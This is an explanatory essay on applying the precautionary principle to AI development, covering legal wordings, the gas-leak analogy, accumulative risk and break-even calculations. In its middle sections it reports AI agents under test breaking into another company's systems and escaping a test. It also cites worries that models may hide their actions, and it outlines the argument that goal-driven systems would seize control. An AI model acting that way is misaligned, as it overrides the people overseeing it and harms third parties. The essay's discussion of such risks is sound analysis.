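# The precautionary principle applied to AI development before harms are observed

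## What does the precautionary principle say?

The precautionary principle is a rule for deciding about activities that might cause serious harm while the science is unsettled. Its mildest form forbids delaying protective measures merely because proof of the harm is missing. Stronger forms require the measures. Governments first wrote the principle into environmental law and later extended it to public health and consumer safety. People now invoke it in debates about whether to hold back artificial intelligence systems when the worst of the feared harms have not yet happened.

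The precautionary principle was a response to a record of regulators acting too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to the lungs because no causal link had been proven, and by the time researchers established the link, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. According to the OECD's *The precautionary principle*, Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 did not require authorities to demonstrate that an impact would occur, and a risk that was not too remote could justify protective measures or a ban. West Germany followed in 1970 with a clean-air law based on *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight". No wording of the principle has won general agreement since, and the OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions.

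### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Hazard, risk and uncertainty have distinct meanings that ordinary speech blurs. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the deep water under a frozen pond, and it remains one whether or not anybody steps on the ice. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so it depends on exposure. If the town fences off the pond, the risk is close to nil. If the town instead leaves the pond open, measures the ice every morning and records how often ice of that thickness has given way, a skater can estimate the odds of falling through. Uncertainty, in the strict sense, is when the possible outcomes are known but there is no sound way to estimate their probabilities. A skater on an unfamiliar, snow-covered pond faces uncertainty, knowing only that the ice will either hold or break. The economist Frank Knight gave the distinction between risk and uncertainty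 its classic form in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), which Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, still cites in a discussion of environmental regulation.

Precaution applies when people don't know the odds. The OECD reserves the word "prevention" for cases where people know the odds and can weigh costs against benefits in the usual way. For precaution, the OECD quotes two economists who define it as managing the wait for better scientific information.

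In practice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision-makers usually have a vague sense of how likely an outcome is, too vague for a meaningful figure but too informative to ignore. The skater on the strange pond, for example, may know that it has been freezing hard for two weeks, which is some evidence that the ice will hold. Most claims about catastrophically dangerous AI are similar, in that there are reasons to think a given harm more or less likely but no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

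### Three wordings

The most widely quoted wording comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its Principle 15 says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This demand is weaker than it sounds, because the damage has to be serious or irreversible, the measures have to be cost-effective, and states apply the principle "according to their capabilities". It also rules out only one reason for inaction, incomplete proof, so a government that does nothing because a measure costs too much has not breached it. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the principle's best-known critics, calls weak versions of this sort "unobjectionable and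 important" in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the principle than Rio's. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, even if some of the causal links remain unproven. It omits the Rio qualifiers "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public".

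The burden of proof determines whether those who fear the harm or those who want to go ahead have to produce the evidence. Critics have sometimes taken the Wingspread rule to require proof of absolute safety, which is impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a misreading. On its reading, the proponent has to meet some fixed standard of evidence, and the rule's effect depends largely on how high that standard is. Who carries the burden also affects what people learn about the risks. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker can easily lose by studying it and may prefer not to. A maker that has to show safety first has a reason to run the studies. The encyclopedia takes this argument from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who proposes that the two sides share the burden, with opponents bringing some evidence of serious harm and proponents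 providing information about what they are doing.

The third wording is the closest to a working procedure. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) applies the principle only after someone has identified a possible harmful effect, scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can, and the evaluation has left the risk uncertain. The view of a credible minority of scientists counts. Whether to act is then a political decision about what level of risk a society will accept, and the Commission allows that the right answer may be to do nothing or to fund research.

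If the authorities do act, the measures must be proportionate. They must not aim at zero risk, and officials should look for less restrictive ways to achieve the same protection, though the Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, giving public health more weight than economic interests. The measures are provisional. They last as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high to impose on society, and research must continue in the meantime. The Commission ties their review to advances in knowledge rather than a fixed date. In effect, every measure is tied to some finding or event that would let the activity go ahead.

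The Commission is more cautious than the Wingspread group about shifting the burden of proof. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, explains that in most cases consumers have to demonstrate the danger of a product already on the market. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions. For other products, officials may shift the burden to the producer case by case, but never as a general rule.

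Academic critics cited by the OECD have found two gaps that matter for AI. The Commission never set the minimum evidence needed to trigger the procedure, and it assumed that authorities can easily reverse a precautionary decision when new findings come in.

### Four versions and one new model

"Weak" and "strong" are the ends of a scale, and the OECD's *The PP as a regulatory approach* describes precaution as a "continuous variable". The American legal scholar Richard Stewart identified non-preclusion, margin of safety, best available technology and prohibition as four points on that scale. The differences between them are clearest when all four are applied to a single case. Suppose a company has finished training a new AI model that, in tests, gives unusually good answers to questions about growing dangerous viruses. Nobody has been harmed, and specialists disagree about whether the answers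 would bring an amateur any closer to making a weapon.

Under the non-preclusion version of the principle, found in the Rio Declaration, uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation. A regulator may not dismiss a possible harm from an AI model just because specialists disagree about it. After investigating, the regulator may still let the company release the model without conditions.

Under a margin of safety, regulators keep an activity well below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm. Toxicologists routinely take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get an acceptable dose for people. For the AI model, the regulator would need an equivalent of the dose, perhaps a score on a virology test or the computing power used in training, and would forbid release above a threshold set somewhat below the value that causes concern. But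 the regulator would lack the experimental evidence that toxicologists have about how harm increases along the scale.

Under the "best available technology" version, the company may release the model only with the best available safeguards, such as filters that block questions about viruses, checks on who the customers are, and protection against theft. This requirement ends if the company shows that the model poses no appreciable risk. In a young field, however, even the best available safeguards may be poor. The prohibition version avoids this weakness but is more restrictive, because the company may not release the model at all until it has shown that the model poses no appreciable risk.

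The burden of proof is on the regulator to justify a limit under non-preclusion and margin of safety, but on the company to justify being free of one under best available technology and prohibition. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects rules that require bans or technology controls whenever a risk is uncertain, arguing that they are conceptually unsound and would leave society worse off. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong form "paralyzing" because inaction carries risks too. Stewart still wants regulators to consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity proceeds. By that reasoning, even an opponent of strong precaution could hold the virus model back for a while if a better test could be ready soon.

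### The structure under the wordings

All these versions specify a level of harm, a level of evidence and a measure to take. If an activity threatens harm at least that bad, and the evidence for it is at least that good, the measure should be taken. In an account described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls these three parts a tripod.

| Version | Level of harm | Level of evidence | Prescribed measure |
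|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty; no minimum stated | Cost-effective measures, with no delay on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven; no minimum stated | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects that may breach the level of protection a society has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate and reviewable measures, from research to a ban |
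| Stewart's prohibition version | Significant harm | An uncertain potential for it | A ban until the proponent shows no appreciable risk |

Most disagreements about precaution are about where to set these three. For example, contributors to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching project at the University of Texas, count the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act as an application of the principle. When they ask whether the principle helps anyone judge AI development, they answer "probably not". They consider the level of harm "surely met", since many experts fear catastrophe, but they doubt that the evidence is strong enough for the principle to apply. A reader who agreed with them about the harm but required less evidence could reach the opposite conclusion without disagreeing about whether precaution is ever justified.

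Setting the level of evidence means choosing whether to risk more false alarms, which stop something safe, or more missed dangers, which let something harmful through. Scientists ordinarily guard against false alarms, because a false finding distorts later work. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that regulators should instead guard more against missed dangers, because a false belief that a product is safe can be disastrous.

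The three settings also depend on one another. Steel requires that a version of the principle not recommend against its own measure, and that regulators pick the least costly measure that passes this check. The economist Alan Randall adds that a measure needs less evidence to justify it if it also produces evidence. By his reasoning, an outright ban on the virus model needs stronger evidence than a trial with a few hundred vetted users, because both would protect the public but the trial would show much more about how people use the model.

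### Where restraint can fall

A precautionary measure also has to apply at a particular stage, and AI development has several. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Restraint on such a model can be any limit on building, training, releasing or using it, from a short delay to a ban.

Developers first train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training software changes the weights bit by bit until the program predicts the data well, which takes thousands of specialised chips and can last for months. In further rounds of training, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Because nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, the developer learns what the model can do largely by testing it. During and after training, staff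 and outside specialists measure the model's skills and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Employees often then use the model for the company's own code and research before the company releases it to the public. The company may offer access through an app or a programming interface, which it can later restrict or shut off, or it may publish the weights for anyone to copy.

A government or a developer can therefore decline to start a training run, cap its size, keep a finished model isolated during tests, bar employees from using it, delay its release or limit who gets it. The right stage to intervene depends on when exposure begins. A restriction on release is early enough if the danger lies in what customers might do with the virus model. It comes too late if thieves might steal the weights, or if the model might do damage once employees have connected it to the company's computers. Publishing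 the weights also raises a difficulty for the Commission's demand that measures be open to review. A regulator can lift a ban on publication whenever the evidence improves, but it can't recall the weights once thousands of people hold copies, whatever later evidence shows.

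## What does the gas-leak argument claim, and does it carry over to AI?

People who want AI developers to hold back often argue by analogy that you don't strike a match to find out whether there is a gas leak. The argument circulates informally, usually as that one sentence, but it has five premises when written out in full.

1. There are signs of gas.
2. A flame ignites gas.
3. The loss would be large, and nobody could undo it.
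4. Not striking the match costs almost nothing.
5. A test and a remedy, such as a gas detector and open windows, will soon end the wait.

The conclusion is that nobody should strike the match, and that "nothing has exploded yet" is no defence for striking it.

Official safety advice mostly agrees. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *Natural Gas Safety* lists warning signs such as a hissing sound or a smell of rotten eggs. Residents who notice them should stop what they are doing, go outside and call the gas company, without looking for the leak themselves. The US pipeline regulator's *Pipeline leak recognition and what to do* warns against using matches, light switches, car engines and doorbells, because any of them can make a spark. Residents don't have to estimate the odds of an explosion before following this advice. Leaving the house takes little effort, and someone better equipped will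 deal with the leak.

### "Nothing has exploded yet"

Simple chemistry can test the last step of the argument. Methane, the main component of natural gas, burns in air only at concentrations between roughly 5 and 15 percent. Below that range there is too little fuel, and above it there is too little oxygen. Suppose a leak adds one percentage point of methane to a closed kitchen every ten minutes, and somebody strikes a match each time. The matches at 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent burn harmlessly. The person striking them may feel surer with every match, but the next, at 5 percent, could cause an explosion. If gas is still building up, a match struck safely at 3 percent is weak evidence that a later one will be safe.

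In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) describe a related mistake as the Russian roulette fallacy. Surviving even many trials does not make the next one safe. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull, a player has a 58 percent chance of surviving three pulls, so three survivals are poor evidence that the gun is empty. The kitchen is a harder case because the early matches carried no danger and the later ones carry a great deal, while the odds in roulette stay the same from one pull to the next.

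AI developers have released increasingly capable models without a catastrophe. If the danger depends on capability, that record resembles the matches at 1 to 4 percent, because each new model is more capable than those in the record. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 followed this pattern, after nearly five years of safe shuttle flights. The philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that engineers at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets wanted to delay the launch because the forecast was below freezing. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and seven people died. The engineers were worried about the cold at that particular launch, and safe flights in other conditions did not address that concern.

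The safe record of AI releases is still strong evidence that models like those already in use, with the safeguards they have, do not usually cause catastrophes. The record would count for more if AI dangers, unlike a match lit in a kitchen with a gas leak, tended to produce small accidents before large ones.

One accident of that kind may have happened in July 2026, when a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Agents are AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.) In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, published in a newsletter that November, Gyges (2026) points out that no big incident has followed and attributes this to companies watching their systems more closely. A few quiet months are weak evidence, for the reasons above. The explanation is better evidence, if it is true, because closer supervision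 would change the conditions, as a plumber does by reducing the leak. Outsiders could check it by looking at what the companies now do.

### Do the premises hold for AI?

The July break-in is also the best candidate for a warning sign like the smell of gas. The Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying that AI models are now "doing felonies by themselves". People inside the industry are worried too. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

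Franzen himself is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people. A 2026 commentary on the news site Salon goes further, arguing that talk of doom attracts investors and that a model's escape from a test shows only that the tester's safeguards were poor. Suspicion about motives is a reason to give less weight to estimates from company staff, but it doesn't change the fact that the break-in happened. Even if poor safeguards allowed the escape, it was still an escape, just as a gas leak caused by careless plumbing is still a leak. But breaking into a company's computers falls far short of ending humanity, and the incident gives little indication of how large the danger is.

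Price argues that the larger the possible loss, the less evidence people should need before they take a warning seriously. In his view, anyone who wants to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI has a much heavier burden of proof than someone who takes it seriously. This is a good reason to investigate faint signs of danger, but it doesn't show that every faint sign justifies a ban, since studying a risk is also a way of taking it seriously.

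The claim about ignition is much less secure for AI than for gas. Nobody doubts that a flame ignites air containing 10 percent methane, because people have seen it happen many times. For AI, the corresponding step is a chain of reasoning. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, sets out that reasoning and the replies to it. The argument is that nobody has a good way to specify human goals for a machine, that most other goals would give a powerful system reasons to seize control, and that a harmful goal may be useful for a while. For example, an AI system with the sole aim of maximising a company's revenue might make the company richer for some time before it had enough influence to pursue that aim at everyone else's expense.

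Gyges replies that today's AI systems need electricity, hardware and maintenance from people around the clock, so people can turn them off. That is convincing for a system whose owners are watching it and want it to stop. But Gyges also accepts that owners sometimes forget to turn a system off or fail to pay attention, and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety told the Los Angeles Times that future models may hide what they are doing until a catastrophe is under way. A person with bad intentions could also give a system a harmful goal, in which case the reasoning about what machines would want is unnecessary. The most anyone can say when applying the gas-leak argument to AI is that a catastrophe might happen, by more than one route.

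The gas-leak comparison may understate the case for caution, because the loss from AI could be larger. A gas explosion can kill a family, but it doesn't spread to other towns, and other people can learn from it. Taleb and colleagues leave such local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and reserve the precautionary principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and that nobody can reverse. Human extinction is plainly that kind of harm, but many other harms from AI are not, because a company can withdraw a faulty product and compensate the people it hurt. The premise about the size of the loss is therefore true of the worst outcomes, and how much those should influence a decision depends partly on how likely they are.

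The gas-leak argument assumes that waiting harms nobody. That is true of leaving a match in its box, but it is false for AI, or at least should not be assumed. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, mentions economic growth, better public services and medical uses among the reasons for developing advanced AI. A delay would harm any patient whom the delayed model would have helped. Taleb and colleagues faced a similar objection about genetically modified crops, which supporters defend as a way to reduce hunger. They compared this defence to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. The comparison is fair only if the chance of ruin is real and poverty has other remedies. They argue that hunger does have other remedies, such as better farm policies. It is much less clear whether the diseases and other problems that AI might help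 to solve also have other remedies.

The assumption that the wait will be short carries over to AI least well. A gas company can send someone with a meter, but AI developers have no instrument they can use to reliably distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Without one, "do not strike the match" becomes a prohibition with no end date, which needs much stronger reasons than a wait of perhaps an hour.

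Even with methane, airing out the room is not a simple remedy. The City of Meriden's *Suspect a gas leak?* tells residents not to open doors or windows. In a room with more than 15 percent methane, fresh air would at first increase the danger by diluting the gas into the explosive range.

### Which act is the match, and who holds it?

Suppose the gas stands for what an AI model is able and inclined to do, and the match for an opportunity to do it. Training then adds gas to the room, and a developer strikes the match by releasing the model to the public or giving it tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's computers. Developers also train models by having them carry out tasks with tools, so the first match may be struck well before training ends, and precautions taken only afterwards may come too late.

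The July break-in fits the slogan well, because OpenAI was testing the agents and the test itself did the damage. A chemist who wants to know whether a mixture burns can ignite a small sample inside a strong vessel. The equivalent for AI is a test on computers with no connection to the outside world, and its safety depends on how well those computers are isolated.

Using AI to build more AI is the hardest act to fit into the gas-leak analogy, because it both adds gas and makes sparks. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares it to matches that light themselves, build new matches and then build flamethrowers.

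Kluth uses a Cold War image that he credits to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two adversaries stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, since both would burn, but each can provoke the other and so raise the chance of an accident. Both know the room is full of fuel, but neither can predict what the other will do. In the gas-leak picture, only one person is in the room, and the uncertainty is about the fuel. AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty.

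When several people hold matches, one person's restraint achieves less. If five firms each have an independent 10 percent chance of striking a match, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent. If one firm puts its matches away for good, that chance falls only to about 34 percent, and the firm gives up whatever it hoped to gain. All five might prefer that everyone stop, but each may still carry on because it expects the others to cheat. Kluth sees the same problem between the United States and China.

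In the gas-leak argument, most people in the building hold no matches but would burn with the rest. A homeowner alone in a remote house might claim the right to take that risk, but someone in a block of flats has no such right. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He also doubts that people who have spent years building something can think critically about what might go wrong with it. On this view, the drawbacks of waiting still matter, but a firm that wants to go ahead has to show that other people would benefit enough to justify the risk to them.

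### One explosion or a slow build-up

A gas leak ends in a single blast, and many accounts of AI catastrophe also end in a single event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the term "decisive" for the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people because they might switch it off or because it can use their bodies as raw material.

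Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "accumulative" risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a major problem. In her main illustration, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, attackers use networks of hacked household devices against power grids, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. Because this is a thought experiment, it doesn't show how likely such a collapse is, but it does describe how a catastrophe could happen without superintelligence.

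The gas-leak analogy can also describe accumulative risk, but it then supports a different precaution. Gas builds up gradually, and once there is enough of it, almost any spark can ignite it, which is why the pipeline regulator warns about doorbells. If the danger from AI accumulates in this way, guarding against one well-known trigger, such as the release of a superintelligent system, won't help much. It would make more sense to limit how far vital institutions depend on AI and keep them able to absorb a shock, much as one would stop a gas leak and ventilate the room.

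A period without accidents is even less reassuring here. Vredenburgh, who builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction, gives the example of banks that held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the failures that might have led to stricter rules did not happen. The system kept coping with shocks until reserves were too low, and regulators who waited for a warning accident would have acted too late.

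Vredenburgh's commentary also raises a difficulty for the precautionary principle. Each slightly better model adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, so a regulator who judges each release separately will probably allow them all. A regulator who judges the releases together may find the total risk too high. If each release carried a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, for instance, a hundred releases would carry a chance of nearly 10 percent. The principle does not specify whether to judge releases separately or together. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to judge them together, given how they have handled climate change.

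Coal mines deal with a similar problem by controlling the total level of methane. Ventilation engineers keep it far below 5 percent, so nobody has to decide whether one more small seepage would matter. They can do this because they can measure the concentration. AI regulators would need a comparable measure of how fragile society has become. Vredenburgh points to central banks' stress tests, which estimate how a sudden shock would affect banks, and says researchers have yet to develop anything similar for AI.

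### What a picture can prove

Other analogies support caution without a warning sign like the smell of gas. The Salon commentary asks readers to imagine a cable car stopped at the top of a steep hill in San Francisco. They don't know where the tracks lead, whether anything is in the way or whether the rails are sound, and they can't see a conductor. The writer says that of course nobody should release the brakes. The Los Angeles Times commentary asks what would happen if Boeing sold tickets for a six-winged jet before testing whether it could fly. People could object without finding a fault in the jet, because aircraft makers have to show that a product is safe before selling it. In both analogies, ignorance alone is supposed to justify caution, which makes them easier to apply to AI than the gas leak, but also easier to apply to almost any new invention.

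All these arguments have the same form. Striking the match is wrong, releasing the model is like striking the match in the ways that matter, and so releasing the model is wrong. Most of the disagreement is about which ways matter, and whoever invents the analogy can settle that in advance by choosing its details. In the cable-car analogy, for example, the only benefit of releasing the brakes is the pleasure of watching the car go fast. A reader who accepts the analogy has accepted, without argument, that AI offers nothing more valuable.

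The gas-leak analogy can still refute a general rule. Anyone who says AI is safe because it has caused no catastrophe so far is assuming that whatever has done no harm yet will do none next time. The kitchen at 4 percent methane is a counterexample, which is enough to refute that rule however little AI resembles methane. The analogy can also test whether people are consistent. Someone who would stay out of the kitchen but release the model should be able to explain the difference, and there may be a good explanation, such as the benefits lost by waiting. But the analogy provides no facts about AI, so the chance that a particular model is dangerous has to be estimated from evidence about that model.

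Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, made a case for caution in 2026 that hardly depends on an image like the gas leak. In a column that The Irish Times reprinted as *'I told you so' will be too late*, he argues that slowing AI down is rational when the risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". His case doesn't require a risk of extinction, since he thinks that rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. He accepts that AI companies may have selfish reasons for wanting a slowdown, such as relief from an expensive race or the chance to form a cartel. He replies that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power because those industries can do huge damage.

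Wolf expects governments to do little, and he describes three possible outcomes. The fears may prove exaggerated, and life will go on. There may be a disaster that people survive, after which governments bring in strict rules, as Britain did for medicines in the 1960s after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. Or there may be a catastrophe, after which it will be too late to learn from the mistake. This third possibility makes waiting for proof so dangerous. Wolf's argument also avoids some of the problems with the gas-leak argument. He asks for a slower pace and admits that it will be hard to achieve, so he doesn't need to assume that restraint has no drawbacks or that a detector is on its way. But he doesn't say how likely the third outcome would have to be to justify the drawbacks of a slowdown.

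## How likely must a harm be before restraint is worth its cost?

The probability at which a slowdown starts to justify its drawbacks depends on three other quantities. Let C be the cost of restraint, L the loss if the harm happens, and r the share of the risk that restraint removes. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody holds back. Restraint lowers that probability by p × r, so on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, p*:

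p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose that waiting outside for the gas company costs a householder $20 worth of time, and that an explosion would do $500,000 of damage. If only a lit match could set off the gas, not lighting one removes the whole risk, so r is 1. The break-even probability is then 20 / 500,000, or 1 in 25,000. Someone who smells gas doesn't need to know the exact probability of an explosion, as long as it is clearly higher than that.

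Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the figures here are invented. In this example, restraint costs 1 percent of one year's world output, and the catastrophe costs 50 years of output. If restraint removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability p* is 0.01 / (0.1 × 50), or 0.2 percent. If it removes only a hundredth, p* is 2 percent. If it removes less than one part in 5,000, it isn't worth its cost even when the catastrophe is certain.

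People who agree about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about restraint, because they expect it to achieve different things. In the earlier example of five firms holding matches, one firm's permanent restraint cut the chance of a fire from about 41 to 34 percent, which makes r about 0.16. If nobody learns anything during a delay, it may only postpone the danger, and r could then be close to zero. The value of r also depends on which precaution is taken, so nobody can say whether precaution is justified without specifying the precaution.

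### Big bang, low bar

Price sums up the idea that we should ask for less evidence when more is at stake as "Big bang, low bar". In the formula, likewise, doubling L halves p*. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

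Under the formula, research into a risk can be worth its cost at a much lower probability of harm than a ban. In the invented AI case, suppose a research programme costs a millionth of a year's world output, roughly $100 million, and its findings reduce the risk by a thousandth. Its break-even probability is 1 in 50,000, a hundred times lower than the 0.2 percent for the costlier restraint.

Price also suggests how safe AI should be. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, flying has a serious accident about once in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. At that level of risk, the restraint in the invented case, which costs 1 percent of output and removes a tenth of the risk, would break even only if the catastrophe cost a million years of output. Someone who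 counts many future generations might put the loss that high. Otherwise, the aviation standard is a goal for when safety costs little. It doesn't show that restraint is worth any cost until AI meets it.

### When there is some evidence to go on

So far the regulator has had to choose using p alone, but often an imperfect test is also available. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators trying to tell aircraft from noise, shows how to combine a test result with how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

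Suppose a test gives every AI model a score. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap. The distance between the two averages, divided by the spread of the scores, is the test's *discriminability*, written d′. A test with a d′ of 0 is worthless, and a higher d′ means less overlap. The regulator restrains every model that scores above some cut-off. A low cut-off produces more false alarms and a high one more missed dangers. On average, mistakes cost least if the cut-off is the score at which

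(chance of that score from a dangerous model) / (chance of that score from a safe model) = [(1 − p) × cost of a false alarm] / [p × cost of a missed danger]

In the invented AI case with r at 0.1, a false alarm loses 0.01 years of output to unnecessary restraint. A missed danger loses 4.99 years on average, which is the 5 years restraint would have saved minus the 0.01 it would have used. The table gives the best policy for two values of p, one above and one below the break-even point of 0.2 percent, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

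| Quality of the test | If 0.1% of models are dangerous | If 0.4% of models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless (d′ = 0) | Restrain none | Restrain all |
| Modest (d′ = 1) | Restrain 12% of safe models and 42% of dangerous ones | Restrain 58% of safe models and 88% of dangerous ones |
| Strong (d′ = 3) | Restrain 4% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones | Restrain 10% of safe models and 96% of dangerous ones |

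If a test gives no information about whether a model is dangerous, the rule is the same break-even formula as before. A good test makes the choice less stark, because developers can go ahead with most safe models and stop most dangerous ones.

The same calculation can justify acting without waiting for a test. If the catastrophe were a hundred times worse and 0.4 percent of models were dangerous, the best cut-off on the modest test would be so low that practically every model would exceed it, and the score would almost never change the decision. This is a mathematical version of the weak precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection. A regulator would still have to decide how unlikely a test must be to change its decision before it can act without waiting for the result.

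At the opposite extreme, false alarms do so much damage, or danger is so rare, that hardly any score would justify restraint. The regulator should then let the activity go ahead without waiting for proof of safety. This corresponds to a weak version of the innovation principle, which European industry representatives have promoted since 2013. Under that principle, officials should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. The weak precautionary and innovation principles are compatible because they apply to different cases, depending on how much damage each kind of error does and how likely danger is. The strong versions conflict. One holds that no benefit can make up for a possible harm, and the other that no possible harm can justify losing an innovation, so neither allows harms and benefits to be weighed against each other.

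When a harm is neither very likely nor very unlikely, the best course is to wait and monitor, because the evidence could still point either way. Regulators sometimes do this through a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial with limits on its length and the number of users. The limits cap the damage if regulators have missed a danger, and the trial improves the evidence. Britain's medicines regulator started a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024.

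A sandbox is harder to justify for a general-purpose AI model. Supervisors of a program that reads X-rays can list the mistakes it might make and estimate the cost of each. Nobody can do that for a model that people may use for almost anything or combine with other tools. The calculation also requires figures that opposing groups can agree on. If the groups don't trust the test, the top row of the table applies again, and a small disagreement about costs can lead one group to favor restraining every model and another to favor restraining none.

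### Three reasons to go beyond the average

Comparing average costs and benefits leaves out some of what people care about when a loss is permanent. Three arguments are meant to account for what it leaves out.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument from option value in 1974. Their example was a stretch of wilderness that somebody wants to develop. Society can preserve the wilderness this year and still develop it next year, but it can't undo development. When people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has the extra benefit of letting them use that knowledge.

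Suppose a company can publish the weights of an AI model. Publishing brings a benefit of 100 if the model is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 percent. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 on average, which is better than never publishing. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 90 but reveal for certain whether the model is safe. The company would then publish only if the model was safe, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5 on average. If the year revealed nothing, publishing at the end of it would be worth only 35.5, so publishing at once would be better.

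Option value is therefore a reason to delay only when the delay produces knowledge. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits when people expect to learn more and today's actions add irreversibly to future risk. For harms that accumulate, the result depends on assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or about how the possible risks are distributed. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't benefit from what researchers learn later.

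The argument from ruin is about risks that people take repeatedly. A gambler who stakes everything on a coin toss that triples the stake on heads and loses it all on tails turns $1 into $1.50 on average. But a gambler who does this ten times has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending with any money, and the average is high only because the fortune in that one case is enormous. Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that a society taking repeated risks of irreversible, system-wide harm is in the same position. If the risk never falls below some fixed level, ruin eventually becomes almost certain, so they reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks.

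How far this argument applies to AI depends on whether the risk keeps coming back. If developers take a 1 percent risk once, then half a percent, then a quarter, and so on, the total never reaches 2 percent. The argument is strongest against an industry that keeps releasing more powerful systems without getting better at making them safe. It is weaker if AI would help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, because holding back then also carries a risk of ruin. A rule against every such risk would forbid both developing AI and holding back.

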